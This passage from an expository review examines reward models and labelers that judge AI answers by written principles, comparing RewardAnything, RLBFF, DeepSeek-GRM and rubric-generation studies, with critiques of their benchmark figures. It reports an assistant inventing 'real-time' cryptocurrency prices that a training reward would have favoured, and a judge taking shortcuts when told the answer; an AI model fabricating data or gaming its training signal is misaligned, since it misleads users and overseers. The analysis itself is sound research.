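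RewardAnything got 81.9% of RABench's pairwise comparisons right. Qwen3-8B scored 71.3% before the training, and three conventional reward models scored between 63% and 71%. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than RewardAnything, at 82.5%, but it was one of the four judges that set the correct answers. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 67.4%. Turning off its written reasoning lowered accuracy to 73.9%. A small model can evidently learn to apply an unfamiliar principle, and written reasoning helps.

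The user of RewardAnything has to supply the principle. Yu and colleagues defend this choice because a customer-service chatbot may need short answers and a research assistant detailed ones, so the same two answers can deserve opposite rankings. Reward models that generate their own principles, they argue, don't allow for this variety. The objection also applies to letting a labeling model choose which constitutional principles are relevant. If relevance depends on the developer's aims, and the prompt gives no sign of them, the labeler can't infer them from the case alone. A constitution can state those aims, but only if its writers thought of them.

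Supplying principles by hand is also laborious when a developer has thousands of prompts. In a case study, Yu and colleagues avoided this work by using one long principle for all 2,000 training prompts. They instructed the reward model to favor refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, and offering gentle alternatives when refusing. The assistant they trained this way wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests and gave more constructive refusals. But a long principle with several conditions is a small constitution, so the reward model still had to decide which part applied to each prompt.

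### Principles from people's comments

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) infers which principles human reviewers consider relevant from their written comments, without asking them directly. For example, a reviewer who complains that some code has no comments in it evidently cared about readability in that case. The researchers, at NVIDIA, started from 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written comments on each answer. They had DeepSeek-V3 turn each comment into principles, mark yes or no for whether the answer met each one, and cite the words in the comment that supported each principle.

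They kept a principle only if all the reviewers of an answer had raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that meant the same thing. The average was 1.27 per comment. The remaining principles are therefore likely to apply, but the filter also discards anything that only one reviewer noticed, so many applicable principles must be missing from the data. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle in 88.9% of cases.

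The reward model trained on this data looks at one answer and one principle and gives a score:

r(x, y, p) = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A yes from the reward model means that answer y to prompt x satisfies principle p. Because the model judges each answer separately, it can't favor whichever comes first. One version gives its verdict immediately and a slower one reasons first, but neither chooses p.

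Wang and colleagues used the slower version to train Qwen3-32B, scoring each new answer by the principle that reviewers had raised about older answers to the same prompt. The model's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. With a conventional reward model trained on similar data, it reached only 47.5. The principles can become outdated, though, because a new answer may have faults that the old answers lacked and that no reviewer's comment covers.

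### How much does the right principle add?

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test whether reward models follow principles. It consists of 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three people agreed that one answer met a certain principle and the other did not. The seven principles cover matters such as clarity, repetition and missing information, and the benchmark supplies the right one for each pair.

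| Reward model | Receives the principle? | PrincipleBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, immediate verdict | Yes | 91.6% |
| Conventional model, similar data | No | 89.5% |
| RLBFF, reasons first | Yes | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything | Yes | 73.5% |

Surprisingly, the model in the second row isn't given the principle but does almost as well as the best model that is, so an answer that fails the stated principle must usually be worse in general. RABench is the harder test of principle-following, even though language models supplied its labels.

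The reasoning models did worse, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their earlier training on math and code taught them to focus on correctness, whatever the principle. If so, these models apply a principle from their training instead of the one they are given. RewardAnything also scored low partly because it got credit only if it picked the same answer whichever order the two answers came in. On JudgeBench, a test of mostly factual and logical correctness, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

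Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much the choice of principle helps. They normally chose a principle for each category of a benchmark. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, the immediate-verdict model's accuracy dropped from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot errors behind a polished style, and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench.

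These gains probably overstate what a labeler could achieve by selecting principles itself. About two-thirds of the RM-Bench gain came from the safety questions, where the researchers used "safety compliance" for prompts the model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" for prompts it should help with. Choosing correctly between those principles requires deciding whether the model should refuse, which is the hard part of the judgment. A labeler would have to decide that without being told which kind of prompt it had.

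The researchers' choice of "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions is also strange. The model scored 74.5% with it and 69.4% with accuracy of information. They say each principle is the one that best fits its category, which is hard to believe here. They may have tried several principles on the benchmark and kept the one that scored highest. If so, a principle can improve a score without being relevant in any ordinary sense.

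RewardAnything had a similar advantage on RM-Bench. Yu and colleagues told their model to put factual accuracy ahead of presentation and length, which is what the benchmark's hard questions test. They reported 86.4% overall, which Wang and colleagues corrected to 83.1% because the average gave too much weight to the larger categories. Both figures measure how well the model does when its users already know which principle matters.

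More recent reward models make the supplied principle optional or open to change. The reward model NVIDIA released with Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026 can compare two answers with or without a list of criteria from the user. The judge in *AdaPRA* (2026), which evaluates AI agents doing data-science work, receives rubrics as input, much as RewardAnything receives principles, but can also revise them.

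## What happens when the judge writes its own principles for each case?

RewardAnything can't score an answer until someone gives it a principle. DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, writes its own principles for each case and then judges by them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025) wanted one reward model for every kind of question, including those whose answers no program can check, and nobody could write suitable principles for every question in advance.

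### Do self-written principles help without training?

Before training a model, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. They used answer pairs from Chat Hard, which contains difficult chat questions, and IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows checkable instructions. Each model judged the pairs without principles, with principles it had written, and with "filtered" principles. To make the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times per pair, and the researchers kept the principles that led to scores matching the correct label.

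| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

GPT-4o gained nothing from writing its own principles. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, gained almost five points on Chat Hard but nothing on IFEval. Perhaps a strong model already applies the principles it would write, while a weaker one benefits from listing them.

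The filtered principles did better, and Liu and colleagues conclude that proper principles improve a judge's scores. But for each pair, the filter kept principles that had already led GPT-4o to the correct verdict on that same pair, and a labeler working on new pairs doesn't know the correct verdicts. GPT-4o also saw both answers when it wrote the principles. If only one answer contains vivid metaphors, a principle favoring vivid metaphors almost determines which answer wins. The scores in the last row of the table therefore depend partly on knowing the correct verdicts. That row also overstates how much filtering helped Gemma, because the filtered principles came from GPT-4o rather than Gemma.

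The answer key helped surprisingly little. GPT-4o got only 77.8% right, even with principles that had already worked on the same pair. Perhaps four attempts rarely produced a correct verdict on a pair that GPT-4o usually got wrong. Or perhaps GPT-4o often reached a different verdict from the same principles, which would mean that the choice of principle affects the verdict less than the method assumes. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

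### How Self-Principled Critique Tuning works

Liu and colleagues responded by training a model to write better principles. Their method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has one model do two things in sequence:

p₁, …, pₘ ~ p_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

C ~ r_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ, p₁, …, pₘ)

The sign ~ means that the model samples text. In the first line, it reads the prompt x and the answers y₁ to yₙ and writes principles p₁ to pₘ. In the second line, it reads all of these and writes a critique C, which ends with a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The subscript θ is the same in both lines because the same network writes the principles and the critique.

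The model's instructions list four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and ask for further ones specific to the question, each with a weight. In one example, a user wants a review of behavioral neuroscience with analogies and metaphors, and the model wrote four criteria: depth of the metaphors (30%), coverage of the core material (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). The model then gives each answer an overall score. No program calculates this score from the weights, so it may not follow from them.

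Training has two stages. In the first, called rejective fine-tuning, an existing DeepSeek model judged each case three times. The researchers threw out attempts that didn't score the best answer highest, along with cases the model got right all three times, since these were too easy to teach it much. For some cases, they told the model which answer was best and kept its attempt if the scores agreed. These hints produced examples for hard cases, but Liu and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique when given them, and a model that already knows the best answer can write principles to favor it.

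The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 237,000 cases, with a very simple reward:

+1 if the best answer's score is higher than every other answer's score

−1 otherwise

A tie therefore counts as a failure. When there is only one answer to judge, the model gets +1 if its score matches the known score.

This rule depends only on the scores, so it rewards irrelevant principles whenever the verdict is right and penalizes relevant ones whenever the critique goes wrong. It penalizes omissions only if they change the verdict. The "best" answer is whichever one the existing preference labels favor, so the model learns to write principles that help it predict those labels. If the labels are mistaken, the training pushes the principles toward the same mistake.

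An example from the paper illustrates the danger. A user asks for five cheap cryptocurrencies with their live prices, then complains that the prices are wrong. In the first answer, the assistant admits that it has no live data and explains where to look. In the second, it apologizes and supplies a new table of "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM wrote six criteria, gave the most weight to accurate real-time prices, and scored the first answer 7 and the second 5. The label marks the second as better, so the paper presents this as a failure.

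The verdict looks right on grounds of honesty, because an assistant without live data could only have invented the new prices. But none of the model's six criteria concerns admitting what the assistant can't know, which is the clearest difference between the answers. In its critique, the model even calls the second answer's prices accurate, though it had no way to check them. During training, this case would have received a reward of −1, and the update would have pushed the model toward preferring the invented prices.

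### Voting over several sets of principles

Because DeepSeek-GRM samples its principles, a second run on the same case can produce a different list and different scores. Liu and colleagues add up the scores from k runs:

Sᵢ* = Sᵢ,₁ + Sᵢ,₂ + … + Sᵢ,ₖ

Sᵢ,ⱼ is the score of answer i in run j. The answers are shuffled before each run so that none benefits from its position. Adding scores across runs also makes ties rarer, since the total over 32 runs can be as high as 320, compared with 10 for a single run.

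Some runs are poor, so the researchers trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict from a run's principles and critique whether its verdict is correct. They then count only the top-rated half of the runs.

In the paper's worked example, two nearly identical programs compute a sequence of numbers, and one of them adds a term that doesn't belong.

| Run | Faulty program | Correct program | Meta reward model's rating |
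|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

All three runs put correctness first, with a weight of 40%. The first run failed because its critique reported an error in both programs when only one had an error. The principles were fine, and voting corrected for the bad critique.

Liu and colleagues read ten of the model's errors from each benchmark and found that the principles were right in most cases. The critiques were more often at fault, because the model lacked expert knowledge or couldn't follow a complex answer. Badly chosen weights also caused some errors. Voting helps with mistakes that vary from run to run, but not with mistakes the model makes consistently.

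### How much do the principles contribute?

The table gives average accuracy over four sets of benchmark results.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| After the first training stage only | 68.8% |
| Full DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one run | 69.9% |
| Without writing principles, one run | 67.5% |
| Full model, 8 votes | 70.6% |
| Without writing principles, 8 votes | 68.0% |
| Full model, 32 votes | 71.0% |
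| Full model, 32 votes, filtered by the meta reward model | 72.8% |

Writing principles added 2.4 points in a single run. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model for this comparison or just stopped it from writing principles. If they just stopped it, some of the loss may come from making the model work in an unfamiliar format. Eight votes added 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without. Liu and colleagues suggest that voting helps because it brings in more varied principles, but a 0.2-point difference is weak evidence for that.

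There is better evidence that training improved the principles themselves. When GPT-4o judged with principles that DeepSeek-GRM had written, it scored 78.1% on Chat Hard and 58.3% on IFEval. These scores are slightly higher than those with the filtered principles, even though nobody used the answer key to choose DeepSeek-GRM's principles. DeepSeek-GRM also did worse with GPT-4o's filtered principles than with its own. But DeepSeek-GRM again saw both answers before writing its principles, so they may have conveyed its verdict as well as its standards. Applying the same principles to new answers to the same question would help separate these two effects.

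Another experiment shows that a principle favoring correctness does little good if the judge can't tell which answer is correct. On questions with a checkable answer, DeepSeek-GRM picked the right response 59.8% of the time with principles and 58.2% without them. When the researchers gave it the correct answer for reference, it reached 91.6%.

Newer reward models score higher than DeepSeek-GRM. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their 8-billion-parameter Mix-GRM averages 79.4% on five benchmarks, against 65.2% for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. They also tested whether a judge should consider more principles. They trained one version on critiques that merged the principles from several independent runs, and another to solve the problem first and then judge by no more than about three principles.

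| Version, after fine-tuning only | Preference tasks | Correctness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critiques | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| More principles | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Fewer principles, problem solved first | 65.9% | 72.8% |

Using more principles helped a little on tasks where quality is a matter of taste and hurt on tasks with one right answer. A labeler that names every principle even slightly relevant to a case may therefore judge worse than one that names a few and checks them properly. Mix-GRM learns from both kinds of critique, and after reinforcement learning it outperformed both specialized versions on both types of task.

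### Criteria from models without special training

Many developers just prompt a model to write criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a judge's accuracy. For each answer, the judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the answer with the higher weighted total wins. The tests used 350 hard pairs from JudgeBench, in which GPT-4o wrote both answers, and about 10,000 human preferences from a collection called PPE.

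| Judge | Criteria | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | None | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Written from the prompt alone | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Written after seeing sample answers | 56.0% | 65.9% |

Criteria written from the prompt alone made both judges much worse. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. But pure noise would give about 50%, and these JudgeBench scores are well below that. Ties could explain the low scores, in which case the criteria were too easy to meet rather than misleading. Two answers from the same model will often both meet a generic criterion, making their totals equal. If a tie counts as an error, a judge that ties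 on 20% of pairs and gets 54% of the rest right will score about 43%.

Showing the judge sample answers before it wrote its criteria removed most of the damage, and GPT-4o scored 11 points higher on JudgeBench than it did without criteria. The samples came from GPT-4o and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some probably contained correct solutions, which would help with JudgeBench's math and knowledge questions. Llama didn't benefit in this way, and on PPE both judges still did slightly better without criteria. Shen and colleagues' own method, which repairs the criteria, beat all of these approaches.

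Other researchers describe similar weaknesses. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that criteria written by untrained models were typically sensible but generic and under-specified. *RubricBench* (2026) found that extra computation did not close the gap between model-written and human-written criteria.

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked in *Learning to Judge* whether models agree with people, and with one another, about criteria. In their GER-Eval framework, five models from the GPT-4o era wrote five to eight criteria for each task, such as summarizing biomedical papers, rather than separate criteria for each prompt. When GPT-4o saw only the task description, 86% of its criteria matched ones that people had used. This figure doesn't measure how many of the people's criteria GPT-4o left out.

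Models also agreed much more readily on criteria than on how to apply them. The researchers had several models score the same texts by criteria that Llama had written, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would give. For replies in casual conversation, agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. For biomedical summaries, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.19. Agreement on the criterion "accuracy" was 0.07, which means the models had almost no common view of which summaries were accurate.

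Despite this, a single model can judge consistently, but its consistency is weak evidence that its judgments are right. Under its own criteria, GPT-4o gave the biomedical summaries the same scores 92% of the time, whether or not its prompt included scored examples. Yet when Siro and colleagues gave it the human criteria, its scores for these summaries correlated at only 0.14 with people's scores, compared with 0.81 for conversation.

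### Recognition and recall

A labeler that picks principles from a constitution has to recognize which ones fit the case, while one that writes its own has to produce them unaided. Psychologists call these tasks recognition and recall, and people usually find recognition easier.

The cryptocurrency case shows the advantage of a list. SELF-ALIGN's rules include one stating that the assistant has no real-time information. A judge with those rules in its prompt would only have had to recognize that this one applied, whereas DeepSeek-GRM had to generate it and didn't. But a list covers only the problems its writers foresaw, as SALMON's trouble with self-praise showed. A judge that writes its own criteria might catch a trick that nobody anticipated.

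Omissions are also easier to detect when the judge chooses from a fixed list. Researchers can ask the model, or a person, whether each of the sixteen principles applies. When the judge writes its own principles, there is no complete list to check, so researchers need an outside standard. This is usually an expert's rubric, and the expert may have missed something too.

A current model can find many of the relevant criteria if its developers help it search. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write criteria for reviewing legal documents and compared them with experts' rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria. They prompted it to search freely, clause by clause, by following a name across documents, and by starting from stated facts. On four test tasks, the resulting pool covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, by GPT-5.6's own assessment. Each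 new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way added 1.5 at most. Changing where a model looks evidently finds more of what it has overlooked than repeating the same request.

The pool was too big to use as a rubric, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the criteria without consulting the experts' list. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria, while a ranking that did consult the list covered the pool's full 87.6% with 60. Selection may look harder than recall here only because the first ranking was crude. It favored criteria that closely resembled others in the pool, so near-repeats rose and anything the model had thought of only once fell. The result shows that repetition is a poor guide to relevance, but it leaves open how well a labeler would choose, because no model read the criteria and judged which ones mattered.

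Some systems give the judge a list of standards but still leave much to its discretion. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, acts as its own critic on tasks that no program can check. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the critic first learned from preference data, then used rubrics it was given to compare pairs of K2's answers. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the model's technical report, lists core rubrics, prescriptive rubrics and rubrics written by people, and describes the critic as having some flexibility to weigh them against its own priors, the preferences it already has from training. The core rubrics cover general behavior, so they work more like a short constitution than a rubric for one prompt. As with silent application, the developers can't see how much each standard counted in a given verdict. If the critic gives a relevant standard almost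 no weight, the effect is the same as omitting it.

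## How well do models judge whether a principle applies?

Researchers can easily collect a labeler's judgments about which principles on a fixed list are relevant, but it is harder to check whether those judgments are right. Much of the direct evidence is about whether two models agree that a principle applies, or whether one model gives the same answer twice. This consistency is useful to know about, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Some studies compare a model's choices with an answer key, though mostly for rules on subjects such as baggage fees and basketball contracts.

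### Six models and sixty principles

Clifford and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on consistency. Their models inferred principles from three public collections of preference labels, then voted A, B or "not applicable" on each principle. Some principles were broad, such as preferring clearer language, and others were very narrow, such as preferring more specific hashtags.

The coverage of a principle is the share of pairs on which a model votes A or B. Coverage agreement is how often two models agree on whether a principle applies. Vote agreement is how often they favor the same answer on pairs where both judge that the principle applies.

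The researchers measured agreement by sampling ten principles from each of six models' lists and having all six models vote on all sixty. They then repeated this with principles from an improved procedure, which discards weak candidates and rewrites mediocre ones.

| Comparison | Coverage agreement | Vote agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models, original principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| One model, repeated runs | 87.0% | 80.5% |
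| Two different models, improved principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its full tables show that this figure belongs to the improved ones.)

Some of the disagreement comes from one weak model, GPT-5.4-nano, which matched the other models' votes on the original principles only 65% to 67% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 matched each other 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a model matched itself. Leaving out GPT-5.4-nano raises average vote agreement to 75% but barely changes coverage agreement, which rises to 84%. Using a stronger labeler may therefore help more with deciding which answer a principle favors than with deciding whether it applies.

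Repeated runs agreed less often than one would expect. Clifford and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the output should have been nearly the same every time. Yet the model's judgment of whether a principle applied changed in roughly one case out of eight. The runs may have differed in the order of the answers or in how the researchers grouped the principles.

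### How much agreement would guessing produce?

An agreement rate of 83% sounds high, but most principles don't apply to most cases, and two models that usually answer "not applicable" will agree often whatever the case is. Suppose each model says that a principle applies in a fraction p of cases, and picks those cases at random. They agree when both say yes or both say no:

chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

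If p is 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.64, or 68%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement gets from this level toward perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.83 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by guessing, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. At this rate, 83% agreement gives a kappa a little below 0.5.

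The real rate was probably somewhat lower than 20%. The original principles that Clifford and colleagues selected for their constitutions covered an average of about 17% of the test data. If the sixty sampled principles had similar coverage, kappa was about 0.4 between models and 0.5 between repeated runs of one model.

After correcting for chance, the models probably agreed more about when the improved principles apply, even though raw agreement fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. The improved principles had an average coverage of about 50%, so guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the observed 80.9% gives a kappa of about 0.6. Clifford and colleagues treat the fall in raw agreement as a sign that the improved principles are more complex and so harder to apply consistently, but the corrected figures don't support that interpretation.

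Even the corrected figures may overstate the models' ability. A principle about hashtags almost never applies, and one about clear language almost always does, so two models could often agree just by following how often each principle usually applies, without considering the particular case. Judging roughly from the published averages and standard deviations for the original principles, two models that guessed at the right rate for each principle would agree about 83% of the time, as often as the real models did. The sixty sampled principles may have been a different mix, so this doesn't show that the models were guessing, but it makes the pooled figure weak evidence that they can tell which cases a given principle applies to. Calculating kappa for each principle separately would be more informative.

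### What counts as "not applicable"?

The prompt discouraged the models from judging a principle irrelevant. They had to be decisive, choose whichever answer fit better when uncertain, and use "None" only if a rule "truly cannot apply to either text". The sample reply in the prompt contained only As and Bs. The models still used "None" for most pairs, presumably because so many principles were very narrow. With broader principles, like those in a typical constitution, the same wording could lead a model to apply nearly all of them.

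Ties cause a further problem. Suppose both answers to the wifi request refuse to help and suggest asking the neighbor for the password. The principle about crime is clearly relevant, but it doesn't favor either answer. Clifford and colleagues define "not applicable" to include ties, but their prompt tells the model to pick an answer unless the rule can't apply at all. Two models could therefore agree about relevance and still vote differently because they handle ties differently.

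The prompt template also has places for the two answers and the principles, but none for the user's question. Unless the researchers included the question in the text of the answers, the models had to judge relevance without it. That would make it much harder to judge whether a principle such as asking for clarification when context is missing applies. Several of the improved principles would also be harder to judge because they contain conditions about the request, such as an exception for users who ask for brevity.

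A labeler choosing from a constitution might do better than these models, because it would normally see the question and its developers could ask it about relevance separately from preference. The study shows that relevance judgments can be unstable, but its exact figures depend a good deal on the prompt.

### When the model has to apply the principle anyway

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested which principles lead a model to the same choices as people. Their labeler, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, had to answer A or B, so it had no way to reject a principle.

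The researchers first checked that the model could follow a principle. They wrote 50 test cases by hand, covering ten principles. Each case had a question, an answer that fit the principle, and one that didn't. The model saw each case with the answers in both orders and picked the intended answer 90.0% of the time. The researchers then replaced the principle with each of the nine others, and the model still picked the originally intended answer 77.1% of the time.

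The 77.1% isn't an ordinary accuracy score, because neither choice is correct when a substituted principle has nothing to do with the question. An indifferent labeler would then pick each answer about half the time. Kyrychenko and colleagues think the figure is high mostly because many of the principles also applied to questions that weren't written to test them. That is plausible, but the intended answers may also have been better in general. If so, a model that ignored the principle and chose the better answer would score well with any principle in the prompt.

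If that happened often, the 90.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the right principle scored only 13 points higher than the wrong ones. Running the same cases with no principle would show how much of the score came from general preference. The examples in the prompt may also have contributed. In one, a user feels down and wants to stay home, the principle favors encouraging people to go to work, and the correct choice is the answer that does so. This teaches a model to apply whatever principle it receives, whether or not it suits the case.

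The main experiment also suggests that general preference played a part. Llama-3-8B judged 1,800 conversations under each of 185 principles and, on average, chose the answer people had preferred 57.8% of the time. "Prioritize Loved Ones" was among the highest-scoring principles at 62.2%, although few requests to a chatbot concern loved ones. The model probably took it as a reason to pick the warmer or more considerate answer. "No Financial Advice" and "Medical Advisory Caution" both scored 51.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. These principles may have applied to few of the conversations, or people may have liked answers that gave advice.

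When a labeler has to use a principle that doesn't apply, its labels may be random, or they may reflect its own preferences instead of the principle. Random labels mostly weaken the training data, but consistent preferences would push the trained model in a direction that the constitution doesn't mention.

### From relevance judgments to a verdict

Errors about relevance matter more under some ways of combining principles than others. Clifford and colleagues compared five methods, using constitutions of 30 principles. Two of them, described earlier, were a judge model that reads the whole list and a simple majority of the separate votes. The other three also used the votes. A priority vote followed the applicable principle that had been most accurate on the training data. A decision tree learned a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the votes, and the program LightGBM combined many small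 trees.

| Method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, improved | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the labels in the original collections. The judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so its decisions could often depend on something other than the votes.

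Relevance may explain part of the difference. With an average coverage of 17%, only about five of the 30 original principles apply to a typical pair. The vote might be three to two, so wrongly including or excluding a single principle can change the verdict. A priority vote is even more sensitive to such errors, because one irrelevant principle near the top of the order decides the case alone. The judge, by contrast, can disregard a principle that technically applies but hardly matters.

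The improved principles reduce this problem because about fifteen of them apply to a typical pair, so one mistake counts for less, and because many state their own limits. To rewrite a principle, Clifford and colleagues showed a model some cases where the principle had led to the wrong verdict and some where it had led to the right one, and asked for conditions or exceptions that would separate them. One rewritten principle favors following numerical limits exactly, unless this introduces factual errors or leaves out something essential. The majority vote then came within a point of the judge's accuracy, which suggests that some of the judge's earlier advantage came from judging when a principle should count. But the new procedure also replaced many trivial principles, which could explain the improvement too.

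The learned methods did no better than counting votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over d principles, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree small enough for a person to read can therefore use only a few principles on any one case.

Accuracy on the final verdict doesn't show that a model used the relevant principles. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and everyday matters, DeepSeek v3.1 produced a constitution that included principles such as understanding the user's concern and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's constitution included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. Each judging by its own constitution, the two models matched people's labels 65.7% and 66.0% of the time, respectively.

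### Checking the choices against people's

The most direct test would be to have people mark every principle in a constitution that applies to a case, then compare the labeling model's choices with theirs. Neither Clifford and colleagues nor Kyrychenko and colleagues did this. Partial versions of the test exist for skills and for rules.

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to choose which skills a good answer to each of 1,740 instructions would need. Given the instruction and a reference answer, GPT-4 picked three skills from a list of twelve, which included factuality, conciseness and harmlessness. Ten students and graduates then scored answers to 200 of the instructions. They could mark a skill as not needed instead of scoring it, and they accepted 95.22% of GPT-4's choices.

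That is a high rate, but it measures only whether the chosen skills were acceptable. The students could reject a skill but not add one, so GPT-4 could have left out the most important skill without lowering the rate. GPT-4 most often chose comprehension, which is hard to reject for almost any instruction. Ye and colleagues also don't compare the rate with how often people would have accepted three random skills.

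When GPT-4 could name any number of skills, it attached general ones such as readability to nearly everything, so the researchers had it choose three. This limits padding, but it forces GPT-4 to leave out a relevant skill when four matter and include an irrelevant one when only two do. The order of the list also affected GPT-4's choices, so the researchers shuffled it for each instruction. A constitution normally keeps its principles in the same order, so a labeler with this bias would neglect the same ones every time.

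Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RuleArena*, do measure omissions. They tested models on airline fees, US income tax and trades between basketball teams in the NBA. For the NBA problems, people who knew the league's rules wrote the cases and listed every rule needed to solve each one, out of 54. GPT-4o then read each model's solution and identified the rules it had applied. Two standard measures describe the result:

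recall = relevant rules applied / all relevant rules

precision = relevant rules applied / all rules applied

Low recall means a model omitted many relevant rules, and low precision means it chose many irrelevant ones. On the easiest NBA problems, OpenAI's o1-preview had a recall of 50% and a precision of 74%. On the hardest, its recall fell to 42%, while its precision was almost unchanged at 75%. GPT-4o's recall fell from 45% to 29%. Both models left out at least half of the relevant rules, and they omitted relevant rules more often than they chose irrelevant ones.

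The rules these now-old models missed most were mainly ones that apply only under certain conditions, such as the fee for an oversized bag. They were less likely to miss rules that apply to every case. Many constitutional principles are also conditional. A principle about medical advice or about children, for example, matters a great deal in a few cases and not at all in the rest. The models also confused similar rules. In one solution, a model correctly stated that a team was below the salary cap, then applied the exception for teams above it.

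Of the measures Zhou and colleagues tried, recall, the share of the relevant rules that a model found, tracked the accuracy of the final answer most closely. But higher recall doesn't guarantee a better answer. Adding a worked example to the prompt often raised recall, yet it lowered accuracy on the harder NBA problems.

### Finding five rules among two hundred

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, tested much newer models on a similar task. They extracted simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, then added conditions, exceptions and conflicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 96 scenarios, each requiring five of these rules. Each model tested received a scenario, a question and a pool of 200 rules, and had to answer the question and cite the rules it used. The table gives recall for five of the eleven models, first when a scenario's rules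 came from one kind of document and then when they came from several.

| Model | One kind of document | Several kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.8% | 45.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 48.3% | 39.6% |

Across the eleven models, 72% of answers missed at least one relevant rule. Recall averaged about 12 points lower when the rules came from several kinds of document. Perhaps related rules are easier to find together because recognizing one draws attention to the others. A constitution that covers honesty, safety, style and respect for the user is more like a set of rules from several kinds of document.

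A current labeler might do better than the models in this test. Yu and colleagues turned off reasoning where they could and set it to low for Gemini, and stronger models have appeared since. Their 200 intricate rules are also much harder to search than sixteen short principles. Some of the omissions may also be failures to cite a rule rather than failures to notice it. When MiniMax M2.7 received only the five relevant rules, it still cited just 84.8% of them, compared with 58.5% when the pool held 200 rules. So more than a third of its omissions with 200 rules would probably have happened even if it had been given only the relevant ones.

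The answer key also has limits. It counts a rule as relevant because DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the scenario around it. People inspected the results but didn't search the whole pool for other rules that might apply. The benchmark's precision score measures whether a model correctly applied the rules it cited, not whether those rules were relevant.

Even among answers that cited all five rules, 66% applied at least one wrongly, and 66% failed the check on the final answer. Models had particular trouble with exceptions. In Yu and colleagues' example of a refund policy, a customer can return an item within seven days, but not after opening it, unless it is defective. A model that finds the first two rules but misses the third will wrongly refuse a refund for a defective item that the customer has opened.

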